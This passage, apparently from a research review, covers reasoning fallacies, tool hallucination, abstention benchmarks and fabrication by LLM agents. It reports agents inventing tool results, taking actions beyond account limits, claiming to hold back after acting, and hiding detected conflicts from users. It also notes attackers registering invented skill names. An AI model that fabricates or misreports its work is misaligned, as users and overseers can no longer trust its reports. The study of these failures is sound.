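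or in words, unpaid invoices are open, this invoice is open, so the customer has not paid. One situation in which both premises are true and the conclusion is false is enough to make the form invalid. A payment that has not reached the books yet provides one, since the rule only says what happens to unpaid invoices. It would be valid to reason from "not paid" to "open", or from "not open" to "paid".

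The fallacious conclusion can still be likely. Suppose that 20 of 100 invoices are unpaid, all of them marked open, and that 5 of the 80 paid ones are still open too. Then 20 of the 25 open invoices, or 80 per cent, are unpaid. An agent that concludes "probably unpaid" and checks recent payments is reasoning well. If it concludes "unpaid" and emails a reminder for every open invoice, it sends five reminders to people who have already paid.

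*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that listeners often take "if" to mean "if and only if". A parent who says "if you tidy your room, you can watch television" usually also means that the child can't watch television without tidying. On that reading, the inference from $Q$ to $P$ is valid, so a model that has learned from everyday text may make this inference because it misinterprets the premise, rather than because it reasons incorrectly from it.

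*Position* (2025) argues that the invalid conclusions of models that have only been pretrained are not fallacies. Given "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. Therefore", such a model will produce "Ann had lunch", but the paper's view is that the model is only continuing the text plausibly, not attempting valid reasoning. This is a good reason not to read too much into tests of pretrained models. The argument is weaker for agents, because their developers train them further to get things right. And if an agent's invalid conclusion leads it to send a customer the wrong email, the effect on the customer is the same whether or not the conclusion counts as a fallacy.

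People make these mistakes too, particularly when the conclusion is believable. "All things with an engine need oil; cars need oil; therefore cars have engines" sounds fine because cars do have engines. The same form yields "all insects need oxygen; mice need oxygen; therefore mice are insects". Language models showed a similar pattern in early tests. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2023) reports that the syllogisms that were hard for the models were also hard for people. The larger models were much more accurate than people on some forms, though still far from perfect.

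By late 2025 the best models had almost stopped making these errors. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, half of which used made-up words such as "blargs" and "zimons". Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 99.6 per cent correctly and six models scored above 95 per cent, while the smallest Llama model scored 51.9 per cent, close to chance.

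Poddar and colleagues also report that 12 of the 14 models scored higher when an argument's validity matched the believability of its conclusion. The average difference across all 14 was almost 11 points. This probably overstates the effect of belief, because they counted conclusions about made-up things such as blargs as unbelievable, so most of the items on which logic and belief "conflict" are valid arguments. Based on the paper's totals, a model that rejected every argument regardless of content would score 78 per cent on the agreeing items and 26 per cent on the conflicting ones, an apparent belief effect of 52 points. The largest reported effect, 47 points, came from a Llama model that rejected 84 per cent of valid arguments. The best models show almost no effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored 100 per cent on the agreeing items and 99.2 per cent on the conflicting ones.

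Language models do less well on harder problems. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used a theory of human reasoning to generate 383 problems that the theory predicts people will get wrong. In one problem of this type, either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does it follow that Mary has an ace? In an earlier experiment, 60 per cent of people said yes, because Sally's king seems to confirm the first possibility. It doesn't follow, because Sally could have a king while John has a queen and another player has a jack.

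The 38 models in the study gave logically correct answers 40.6 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 19 to 92 per cent. Models that users rated more highly did no better, and a larger share of their errors were ones the theory predicts people will make. Reversing the order of the premises, which makes no logical difference, corrected half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fallacies. These problems were built to cause errors, so the average is a poor guide to ordinary reasoning. The prompts also asked for succinct answers, and the reasoning models could use at most 2,400 tokens (chunks of text) for thinking. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that a generally better model is better at every kind of inference.

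### What computer-checked proofs test

By late 2026, AI models were producing computer-checked proofs of major theorems. Proof languages such as Lean reject any step that does not follow by a fixed rule from the axioms, definitions or earlier steps, so a proof that affirmed the consequent would fail. A model whose long proof passes the checker has produced a chain of valid deductions, often one that no person had found before. These proofs show that language models can reason validly, and the fallacy rates from 2023 and 2024 do not indicate what the best models can do in mathematics.

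But a finished proof is weak evidence of how often the model reasoned badly while producing it. The checker rejects faulty attempts, and the model can try again as often as its budget allows. The published proof is correct even if only one attempt in a hundred was valid. An agent deciding whether a customer has paid usually gets one attempt, and no software rejects the inference from "open" to "unpaid".

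Proofs also test only deduction from agreed premises. Much of an agent's work calls for other kinds of inference, such as generalising from a few search results, working out why a payment arrived when it did, deciding whether a source is reliable, and working out what a person meant by an instruction. The typical mistakes in this work are informal fallacies such as hasty generalisation and false cause, which a proof checker cannot detect.

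*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on whether skill at formal logic carries over to everyday reasoning. It tested seven openly available models on 200 short inferences, some of which are treated differently by textbook logic and everyday judgement. For example, in standard logic "you are obliged to tell the truth" implies "you are obliged to tell the truth or lie", but hardly anyone would accept that inference in conversation. The four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, were almost perfect where logic and everyday judgement agree. Where the two differ, their answers tended to follow textbook logic, and instructions to answer the way people naturally do changed this only partly. Ordinary models told to think step by step often came closer to everyday judgement.

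Agreeing with the textbook over everyday judgement is not a fallacy. The researchers decided what counts as everyday judgement without a large survey to back it up, and they tested mid-sized models, not the ones that prove major theorems. But people write an agent's instructions in everyday language. By the same textbook rule, an instruction to send a customer a reminder implies an obligation to send a reminder or delete the invoice. An agent that worked from that implied obligation could comply by deleting the invoice.

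## Invented tools and invented arguments

If models guess because guessing scores well, agents should invent things mainly when they lack the information or tool a task requires. Tool calls are a good way to test this prediction because the software around the model records each one exactly.

### The steps of a tool call

The model first has to decide whether it needs a tool. If it lists last month's unpaid invoices without searching for them, it has made the list up, and the software can't flag the error because there is no call to check. It can also call a tool that the task doesn't need, and the software will run that call like any other. *Beyond Fluency* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) lists both mistakes, along with "solvability hallucination", which means treating an impossible task as possible. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, reports that leading models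 are fairly good at picking a function for a single request but get much worse when they also have to decide whether to call one.

If the model calls a tool that does not exist, the call normally fails at once. Some interfaces restrict the model to the tools on its list. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) compared restricted calls with free-text calls, using ten models and prompts written to provoke bad calls. The models invented tools 34 times when they wrote calls as free text and three times when the interface enforced the list. All three came from two of the smallest models. Because the prompts were adversarial, these counts don't show how often models invent tools in ordinary use.

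Software is much less help in catching the error when the model picks a real tool that is wrong for the job. If a company has one tool for polite reminders and another for final demands, a call to either will go through, even if the model chose the wrong one.

Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, found that models rely partly on habit when choosing a tool, even when they have a list of the available ones. Two small models chose an unavailable or incorrect tool for 19 and 23 per cent of requests when the tools had their original names. When the researchers replaced the correct tool with an equivalent one under another name, the rates rose to 48 and 50 per cent. The researchers also hid the list and asked six models ten times which tool they would call for each request. Depending on the model, an average of 61 to 78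 per cent of the answers to a request named the same tool. The stronger this preference, the more often the model chose wrongly when the list conflicted with it.

The model then fills in the arguments. Software can check them against the tool's specification and reject a call that leaves out a required customer number, adds an argument the tool doesn't have, or gives "soon" as a date. It usually can't tell whether a customer number such as 10482 is the right one. If no customer has that number, a search for unpaid bills may return nothing, just as it would for a customer who owes nothing.

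*The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes a case of this kind from a simulated factory. An agent had to report on defects at the bonding station and searched the database for "BOND-1", but the station's identifier was S4. The search returned no rows, so the agent reported that quality there was excellent, although the station had the highest rate of defect reports on the line that week. In a later experiment with 72 tool calls, the same model invented 43 per cent of the identifiers when it could enter any text. The results come from one mid-sized model on one author's system, but they fit the prediction, since the model had to supply an identifier and had no list of valid ones.

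*Beyond the Leaderboard* describes a similar result from NoisyToolBench, which tests models on incomplete requests. The models tended to make up a plausible value for a missing detail instead of asking for it. The review reports the view that this tendency comes from pretraining.

A request that breaks a service's rules may still produce a normal-looking response. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) cites earlier evidence that this happens when a service states a rule only in prose, where software can't enforce it.

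Finally, the model has to write the call in a format that other software can read. A missing bracket makes the call fail immediately, but other formatting errors can go unnoticed. For example, a tool that expects the month first will read 05/06 as 6 May even if the model meant 5 June. In Iyer's free-text test, Claude Opus 4.8 made eight faulty calls. Each had a value of the wrong type or outside the permitted range, which a simple check would catch.

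### Which errors agents recover from

Agents should recover more easily from a call that visibly fails than from one that returns a plausible result. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, tested recovery by planting errors. They took records of agents working on tasks with real online services, cut each record off partway through, added a faulty call as if the agent had just made it, and had the agent continue from there. The planted call used the wrong tool, left an argument empty, or gave an argument the wrong name or value.

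The table shows how many percentage points the task completion rate fell after each kind of error, averaged over the three models in each group. The small open models have 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the larger ones have 20 to 72 billion.

| Planted error | OpenAI models | Larger open models | Small open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Empty argument | 3 | 7 | 10 |
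| Wrong argument name | 5 | 7 | 14 |
| Wrong argument value | 4 | 15 | 17 |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that most agents quickly correct a wrong choice of tool, but tend to trust the response to a call with bad arguments and move on. For the open models, wrong argument values did by far the most damage, and larger models handled them only slightly better. The researchers suggest that the other argument errors are failures to follow the required format, a skill that improves with model size, while choosing the right value takes reasoning. Feedback may also matter, because a search with an empty customer number will probably fail, whereas a search with the wrong number can return a normal invoice for another customer.

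The paper overstates its conclusion that completion fell by over 12 per cent in most cases of argument error. Its results show a fall of more than 12 points in only 8 of 27 cases. Agents also finished most of the tasks they would have finished without the error. Even InternLM2.5 7B, the worst-affected model, completed 46 per cent of tasks after a wrong value, down from 69 per cent. GPT-4o lost about as much after a wrong value (2.4 points) as after a wrong tool (1.9 points).

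All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, and they were correcting mistakes the researchers had written. An agent might find it harder to notice a wrong customer number that it chose itself.

### Tasks that agents should not complete

Sometimes an agent has no correct call to make because the tool or the information is missing. It should then abstain, by telling the user about the problem or asking a question. *ToolBeHonest* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether models recognise such tasks. Its 700 examples included toolsets that lacked a necessary tool or contained tools with limited functions. Models had to judge whether each task was solvable, plan a solution and identify what was missing. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45.3 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 37.0, mainly because they misjudged which tasks were solvable.

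*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has agents carry out tasks rather than judge them. The benchmark contains 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments with working tools. The agent should complete one task in each pair. The other is almost identical, but a single change to the instructions, the tools or the data means that the agent should abstain. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. One that chooses at random scores at most 25 per cent.

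The changes fall into eight groups. The table shows an example of each from the invoice task, along with the average score of the 17 models tested.

| Reason to abstain | A case in the invoice task | Pairs handled correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | "Send the reminder", with no customer named | 51 |
| Ambiguous action | "Clear" the old invoices, which could mean archive or delete | 39 |
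| Conflicting instructions | Email the customer today, and do not contact them this week | 33 |
| High stakes | Cancel every invoice the company has ever issued | 36 |
| Missing tool | Instructions require an address check that no tool can do | 67 |
| Tool failure | The address check returns an error every time | 56 |
| Conflicting evidence | One record marks the invoice paid, another unpaid | 28 |
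| Risk found along the way | The customer's file contains a legal order not to make contact | 55 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 did best overall, at 59.5 and 59.4 per cent. On average, the models passed 81 per cent of the tasks they should have completed and abstained properly on 59 per cent of the tasks they should not have completed. The benchmark counts a silent stop as a failure, so the 41 per cent failure rate on the second group overstates the harm. In about 18 per cent of the runs where an agent should have abstained, it took no harmful action but didn't explain why. In about 20 per cent it simply went ahead, and in the remaining 3 per cent or so it went ahead and then told the user that it had held back.

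An agent can invent results when a tool it needs is missing. In one case, agents were told to check the availability of disaster supplies before requesting them, but the researchers had removed the tool for checking. Gemini 3 Flash made no tool calls, yet it reported 1,200 units of bottled water, 450 medical kits and a submission number, all of them made up. Claude Opus 4.7 told the user that the tool was missing and offered three ways to proceed.

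In another case, a user asked to transfer $5 million from a personal current account. Three models, including GPT-5.1, read the balance of about $4,800 and called the transfer tool anyway. Only the simulated bank's refusal stopped the payment. The user had supplied the amount, so the models didn't need to invent anything, which shows that not all failures on this benchmark are hallucinations.

The results support the prediction about missing information better than the one about missing tools. Among tasks whose twin they had completed, Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on all of those with a missing tool, but on only 68 to 76 per cent of those with a missing detail. The best models therefore seem to have largely stopped acting as if they had a missing tool, but still fill in details that the user left out.

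Many of the failures come from a readiness to act, not from overlooking the problem. In tasks where the reason to abstain appeared only in a tool's output, 74 per cent of failures came after the agent had received that output. An instruction to check for such problems and refuse if necessary raised Gemini 3 Flash's rate of proper abstention from 44 to 75 per cent, but lowered its success on tasks it should complete from 92 to 85 per cent. The same instruction made Opus 4.7 worse overall. Its rate of proper abstention rose from 79 to 93 per cent, but its success on tasks it should complete fell from 76 to 56 per cent.

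Agents were also no more cautious when the task involved changing something, such as sending an email, although a person normally would be. In cases that called for abstention, they declined or raised a problem 63 per cent of the time on these tasks and 62 per cent of the time on tasks that only required a report.

Language models generated the tasks and environments, and another model judged the agents' replies. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs, and each rated at least 94 well designed, so poor tasks are unlikely to explain the low scores. The newest models tested were from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and later models may do better.

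### Add-ons that do not exist

Agents can also extend their abilities by downloading "skills", packages of written instructions for particular jobs. Public registries hold more than a million of them, so developers often ask an agent which one to install. The agent has no short list to choose from, so it has to recall or look up a name.

Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skills That Don't Exist*, put 15,000 such requests to four models and eight agents. They counted a recommended name as invented if they couldn't find it in the registries or on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. The share of recommended names that were invented ranged from 6.5 to 62.0 per cent across the systems and averaged about 37 per cent for the agents.

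The rate averaged 43.1 per cent on real questions from developer forums, many of which no existing skill could answer, and 29.4 per cent on requests written from the descriptions of real skills. The guessing account predicts this difference. But the second figure shows that models also invent names when a correct answer exists and they can't find it, even though the prompts told them to leave the answer blank if unsure.

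Most of the systems could search the web, but this helped less than one might expect. Models often made up a skill's name by describing the job or borrowing the name of a familiar program. A web search then finds plenty of pages about the job or the program, which don't show that a skill with that name exists. When the researchers instead gave four small models the names of the ten closest real skills, the share of invented names fell from 40.8 to 3.2 per cent. The models still found the right skill no more than 16 per cent of the time.

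These percentages are easy to misread because they are shares of the different names a system produced, not of its answers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, recommended nothing for 91 per cent of 15,000 requests. It invented 35 per cent of the names it did produce, but that was only 81 names. The paper's totals are also inconsistent. The counts for the 12 systems come to about 18,300 invented names, yet the paper reports 5,669 distinct ones and says that 93 per cent of those came from a single system. The finding that every system invented names is more reliable than any exact rate.

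*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) found a similar problem with code repositories, where models invented the owner of 92 per cent of recently popular projects. Attackers can register the invented names and publish harmful software or instructions under them, so a download that would otherwise have failed retrieves the attacker's content.

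## Wrong tool results that agents accept

Tools that supply facts should make agents hallucinate less than chatbots, but only if the facts are right or the agent can tell when they are wrong. Wrong results are hard to detect because an agent usually calls a tool when it doesn't know the answer. A model that has never seen a company's accounts can't compare the balance a search returns with the true balance. It can only judge whether the figure looks plausible, fits the rest of the task, and agrees with a second source.

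Tools sometimes return wrong results because databases go out of date, web pages contain mistakes, and some tools are language models. In three studies from the autumn of 2026, researchers put errors into tool returns and recorded how agents responded.

### How often agents adopt wrong results

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with three tools: web search for factual questions, a sub-agent (a second language model that summarises documents) and a code executor for arithmetic. They took correct tool results and changed only the content that mattered to the answer. If an agent searched for the name of Germany's chancellor, the results might name Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. A summary of the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models, might say that the transformer uses convolution instead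 of attention. They multiplied or divided each result from the code executor by a factor of up to two, and reversed its sign in half of the problems.

The adoption rate is how often agents that received the corrupted content put it into their final answer. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions that the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The table gives average percentages for the 14 models.

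| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7 | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Sub-agent | 28.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Code executor | 85.3 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

Agents rejected some wrong tool results, but they seem to catch mainly the errors that are easy to check at a glance. When the search results gave the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the German chancellor, agents adopted it 12.6 per cent of the time. For made-up names such as "Teslan Fengrave" and wildly implausible dates or numbers, the rate was 36.9 per cent. An agent can reject "11" without knowing anything about German politics, but it needs some idea of who holds the post to reject an invented name. The arithmetic results fit the same pattern. Agents adopted 56 per cent of wrong results that had the right sign and only 15 per cent of those with the wrong sign. They accepted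 wrong sums 13 per cent of the time and wrong logarithms 57 per cent of the time.

Accuracy falls sharply when two tools are wrong at once. In 54 further tasks, six models had to find a literary fact, look up the matching value in a table and use it in a calculation. With correct results, they solved 98.8 per cent of the tasks when a sub-agent supplied the fact and 98.4 per cent when a search did. When both the fact and the calculation were corrupted, they solved 26.2 and 19.8 per cent. These rates are roughly what one would expect if agents judged each result separately. In the sub-agent version, they adopted the wrong fact 49.1 per cent of the time and the wrong calculation 55.0 per cent, so they would avoid both errors in about $(1-0.491)(1-0.550) = 23$ per cent of tasks.

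### When trusting a tool is reasonable

A high adoption rate doesn't prove that an agent is doing anything wrong. If the agent doesn't know who Germany's chancellor is and the search results all name Scholz, "Scholz" is a sensible answer. The override rate therefore covers only questions that the model can answer without tools. For example, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth when they had no tool, but several switched to Albert II after reading corrupted search results.

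The adoption rate also varied more than the override rate with how quickly the facts change. It rose from 60 per cent on facts that never change to 77 per cent on fast-changing ones, where an agent has good reason to prefer a fresh search to its memory. The override rate rose only from 54 to 56 per cent, so agents gave up correct answers about settled facts almost as often as correct answers about fast-changing ones.

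Even so, a sensible agent will sometimes abandon an answer that was right. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent's own answer is right and $r$ the probability that the tool's answer is right. If their errors are independent and exactly one of the two answers is right, the odds in favour of the tool are

$$\frac{r(1-p)}{p(1-r)}$$

which is greater than 1 exactly when $r > p$. The agent should back whichever source is more reliable on that question. If it is 99.9 per cent sure about Laika and search results are right 98 per cent of the time, the odds are about 20 to 1 in favour of Laika. But the models solved only 85 per cent of the arithmetic problems unaided. If a code executor is right 99 per cent of the time, the odds are about 17 to 1 in favour of the tool, and an agent that knows only these averages should report the tool's figure. It will then be wrong every time a researcher has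 tampered with the tool. So the override rate rules out ignorance as an excuse, but it doesn't rule out reasonable deference.

Several other results from Yang and colleagues suggest that reasonable deference doesn't fully explain why agents accept wrong tool results. Muse Glimmer 30B, a mid-sized model, solved 93.0 per cent of the arithmetic problems unaided and adopted wrong results on 4.7 per cent of those it could solve. It still scored 100 per cent when the code executor worked properly, so its resistance to wrong results didn't reduce its accuracy with correct ones. GPT-5.4 nano solved a similar share of the problems unaided (93.6 per cent) but adopted wrong results on 60.2 per cent of those it could solve.

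Six models also received the wrong arithmetic results as statements in the user's message. They adopted 1.8 per cent of the wrong numbers from the user and 40.2 per cent of those from the tool. The models could evidently work out most of the answers themselves, although it may be sensible to trust a calculator more than a person. The two set-ups also differed in other ways, since the models had no code executor when the user supplied the number. For search results, the source made little difference.

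In arithmetic runs where the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B reported the wrong number, it had written the correct value in its reasoning 73 per cent of the time. For the larger Qwen3 235B, the figure was 64 per cent. Both had usually noted a conflict as well. Other companies' models expose only summaries of their reasoning, so their lower figures aren't comparable. Across search and arithmetic, agents that adopted corrupted content warned the user in 4.2 per cent of their final answers, or 1.5 per cent excluding Muse. An agent may be right to trust the tool over its own answer, but that doesn't explain why it fails to tell the user that they disagree.

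The override rate is also reliable only if the test of what a model knows is reliable. In a multiple-choice version with reports on long documents, the rate reached 91.9 per cent. But the questions had four options and the models got only 40.3 per cent right unaided, so many of the answers they "knew" were probably lucky guesses. The arithmetic problems don't have this weakness, because a model is very unlikely to guess a logarithm correctly to three decimal places.

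An agent can also check a result before deciding whether to trust it. This is worthwhile if the check reduces the expected cost of mistakes by more than it costs to run. Suppose that 2 per cent of invoices marked unpaid have been paid, and that a mistaken reminder costs the company 20 pounds in customer goodwill. A check that always finds the payment is then worth 40 pence per invoice. The check is worth nothing if the agent would send the reminder regardless of the result.

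*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested this kind of judgement in 324 written scenarios that stated each partner's reliability and the cost of every option. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9 per cent of the scenarios. The other six models did so in 57 to 82 per cent, and they often checked too much. In one set of 32 scenarios where testing a partner's work wasn't worth the cost, Claude Sonnet 5 tested it in 29. In one scenario, six of the seven models chose a test that cost 0.30 but reduced the expected loss by only 0.046.

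Yang and colleagues found the opposite. One likely reason is that Chu and Huang told the models that their partners were fallible, whereas the agents with corrupted tools had no such warning. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) reports that models using code to solve maths problems can make both mistakes, ignoring correct results and accepting bad ones.

### Loud and quiet faults

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) compared tool failures that produce an error message (loud faults) with those that produce a plausible but wrong result (quiet faults). Six models worked on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated settings such as a file system, a trading account and a travel-booking service. In four-fifths of the 1,920 trials, the software was set to make one tool call go wrong. The loud faults were a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed argument. The quiet fault changed a number by 20 to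 60 per cent, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field.

Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials with a loud fault and 58.8 per cent of trials with a quiet one. They also reported a problem in 26.8 per cent of trials where the call had succeeded, so some of the detections were probably coincidence. If agents would have reported a problem in 26.8 per cent of the quiet-fault trials anyway, the wrong value prompted a reaction in only $(58.8-26.8)/(100-26.8) = 44$ per cent of the rest. The same calculation gives 88 per cent for loud faults.

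Although the three loud faults call for different responses (trying again, finding another tool and rewriting the call), agents detected all three at almost the same rate, between 91 and 92 per cent. Kraishan concludes that agents react to the error message and pay much less attention to the content of the return. A language model judged whether each agent had noticed a problem by reading what the agent wrote next, and its verdict matched a human's on 86 per cent of a sample. An agent that noticed the fault but didn't mention it counted as not noticing. The Qwen models often didn't mention conflicts they had detected, so the 58.8 per cent figure may understate how often agents notice.

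The quiet faults had little effect on what the agents did. After a corrupted return, the simulated environment ended in the same state as in a fault-free run 60.4 per cent of the time. Two fault-free runs of the same task matched each other only 63.3 per cent of the time, so the difference is within normal variation. Only a missing tool clearly lowered this rate, to 39.9 per cent. According to Kraishan, a wrong value that an agent only reads changes what it reports but not what it does. This counts against assuming that a false belief leads directly to a faulty action. But the measure is noisy, and each trial contained only one wrong return. In the invoice task, a wrong return would also affect the action, because the list of unpaid invoices determines who gets an email.

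Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found an even sharper divide. In their main tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to call a tool for an exact value, such as an account balance, but the tool never returned a usable one. The researchers counted a reply as dishonest if it gave a value that the tool's result couldn't support, or blamed a rule or limitation that didn't exist. With a standard instruction to base answers on the tool's output, none of the replies was dishonest when the result's status was "error". When the status was "ok" but the value was replaced by the word "redacted", 45.3 per cent were. That figure includes some replies that presented the unusable content as the answer rather than inventing a number.

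### Incomplete data and silent ingestion

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and made tool calls fail in nine ways. A separate model compared each final answer with the known correct one. Of 2,100 runs with a fault, 45.6 per cent ended in a correct answer and 17.3 per cent in a fabrication, meaning a wrong or unsupported result asserted as fact. In the other 37.1 per cent, the agent reported that the data were unavailable or gave no result.

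Fabrication was most common, at 38.3 per cent, when a tool returned only part of the data. When the operating system refused access to a file, the rate was 15.3 per cent, and 78.1 per cent of runs ended with neither a false claim nor a correct answer. The figure for partial data is probably too low, because in 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, the tool's output contained nothing the fault could degrade.

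In one case, an agent had to add up revenue, but a truncated read returned only half of the rows. The agent reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", when the correct total was 48,750 dollars. It correctly copied and added the rows it received, but it assumed that they were all the rows in the table. In the earlier invoice example, the agent had a note about a second page. Without such a note, an agent has to check for missing rows itself, for instance by querying the database for the table's row count.

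Kaynar and colleagues use the term "silent ingestion" for cases where an agent accepts faulty data as valid when it first sees them and builds its answer on them, without trying again or mentioning a problem. In 91 per cent of the runs where a tool returned partial or garbled data, the agent repeated the call at most once.

The paper argues that agents do not make things up as a last resort after several failed attempts, because agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in only 7.0 per cent of runs, compared with 20.7 per cent for those that retried at most once. However, runs with truncated data weaken this comparison. They all fall into the low-retry group, because truncated data never cause a visible failure, and they raise that group's fabrication rate. When a tool refused access outright, fabrication stayed between 11 and 15 per cent however often the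 agent retried.

A further experiment provides better evidence because the researchers kept the tool and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2 per cent of runs after misleading partial data, 19.8 per cent after an empty result and 16.0 per cent after a message that the data were unavailable. What the tool returns therefore affects how often agents fabricate, although the difference was small for the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, which fabricated in 37 per cent of runs after partial data and 33 per cent after the message that the data were unavailable.

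These results don't show whether the agents noticed the missing data. The Qwen models' reasoning shows that a model can notice a problem and carry on, at least with arithmetic.

In Sethi and colleagues' tests, by contrast, truncation led to dishonest replies only 3.5 per cent of the time. Their tool results were cut off before the requested value, so the model had nothing to report, whereas a model given half a revenue table can still calculate a total. The risk therefore seems to depend less on how much is missing than on whether the remainder looks like an answer.

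Kaynar and colleagues also say that the type of fault determines how an agent fails more than the choice of model does. In their data, fault type accounted for 6.1 per cent of the variation in fabrication and the model for 3.8 per cent, so neither explains much. The choice of model can still make a large practical difference. DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the correct answer about equally often, in 68 and 63 per cent of runs, but DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 5.5 per cent of runs and Haiku 4.5 in 19.0 per cent.

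### When a misleading tool is worse than none

If agents sometimes accept wrong results, a tool could do more harm than good. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blindly Trust It* by running the same agent with the same instructions under three conditions, with a search tool returning the right evidence, misleading evidence or no evidence. The table shows F1 scores on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one page. F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one, from 0 to 100.

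| Model | No evidence | Right evidence | Misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.7 | 65.8 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.3 | 44.8 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.9 | 39.1 | 0.1 |

All three models scored lower with misleading evidence than with none. If a fraction $x$ of tasks have misleading evidence throughout, GPT-4o's average score is $65.8(1-x) + 2.8x$, which falls below its score without search, 52.7, once $x$ is more than about 21 per cent. For Qwen2.5 7B, the break-even point is about 56 per cent. GPT-4o gains less from the tool because it scores higher without it, so fewer bad searches are enough to cancel out the benefit.

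The misleading condition was severe because every search in a task returned the wrong material. When only the first search misled Qwen2.5 7B and later ones worked, its score recovered to 39.1, far above its score with no evidence. A low score doesn't always mean the agent believed something false. GPT-4o used an average of 7.8 of its 8 permitted steps in the misleading condition, so it may often have run out of steps while still searching. Qwen2.5 7B tended to express more doubt in failed runs than in successful ones, which suggests that expressing doubt did not stop it from following bad evidence.

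All of these errors were planted, and real ones may be less persuasive. *ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that tools made on their own. An agent answered questions about images using tools that read text or detect objects, and was asked for its best answer before and after each of 15,782 tool calls. Of these calls, 11.8 per cent turned a wrong answer into a right one and 9.9 per cent turned a right answer into a wrong one.

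In a smaller sample, a wrong tool result overturned a correct answer in 43 of 309 cases (13.9 per cent), well below most of the override rates for planted errors. This may be partly because an agent that can see the image can compare the tool's result with what it sees. The 13.9 per cent figure is rough because the tool results were labelled as wrong by a model, and two rounds of its labelling differed on 35 per cent of the cases.

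### Whether stronger models resist better

Most of these tests used small or older models. Many of the 14 models that Yang and colleagues tested were small or low-cost, such as GPT-5.4 nano and Gemma 4 12B. Kraishan tested versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, and the strongest model Zhang and colleagues tested was GPT-4o, from 2024. In Yang and colleagues' study, bigger models generally adopted fewer wrong results, though not with every tool.

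Yang and colleagues also gave 90 of the search questions to four stronger models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These adopted plausible wrong answers 49 to 59 per cent of the time, and 33 to 40 per cent of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching. The main group averaged 68.0 and 56.4 per cent, so stronger models do seem to resist somewhat better. But the sample is small, and for Sonnet 5 the margin of error on the second figure runs from 14 to 55 per cent. The researchers tested these models only on search, so the results don't show whether they would also give up correct arithmetic.

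In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77 per cent of multi-step tasks when every tool worked, 49 per cent when a tool failed once with an error message, and about 6 per cent when a tool instead returned one wrong result that looked normal. Calling the tool again would have fixed either problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 71, 60 and 7 per cent in the same three conditions. When the prompt warned that tools might fail, success after a wrong result rose to 28 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 and 43 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This suggests that part of the problem is that the models don't expect tools to be wrong.

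Greater ability can make an agent defer more to its tools. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, gave small Qwen2.5 models a tool that predicts which category a research paper belongs to. As model size rose from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, agreement with the tool rose from 60 to 98 per cent. Agreement isn't an error when the tool is more accurate than the model, and larger models may be better at using the tool. But an agent that agrees with its tool 98 per cent of the time can correct very few of the tool's mistakes.

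## Reports of work that was not done

An agent can get correct results from its tools and still give a false account of its work. This matters because many users read only the final report. In the invoice task, the agent might report sending reminders without calling the email tool. It might look up a customer's new address but report the old one. It might find fourteen unpaid invoices and leave two out of the summary, or change an amount. It might also report that the job is finished even though the email tool rejected three messages.

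Benchmarks that score only the final answer can't tell such false reports from honest reports of failure, as Sethi and colleagues point out.

### Work reported without a tool call

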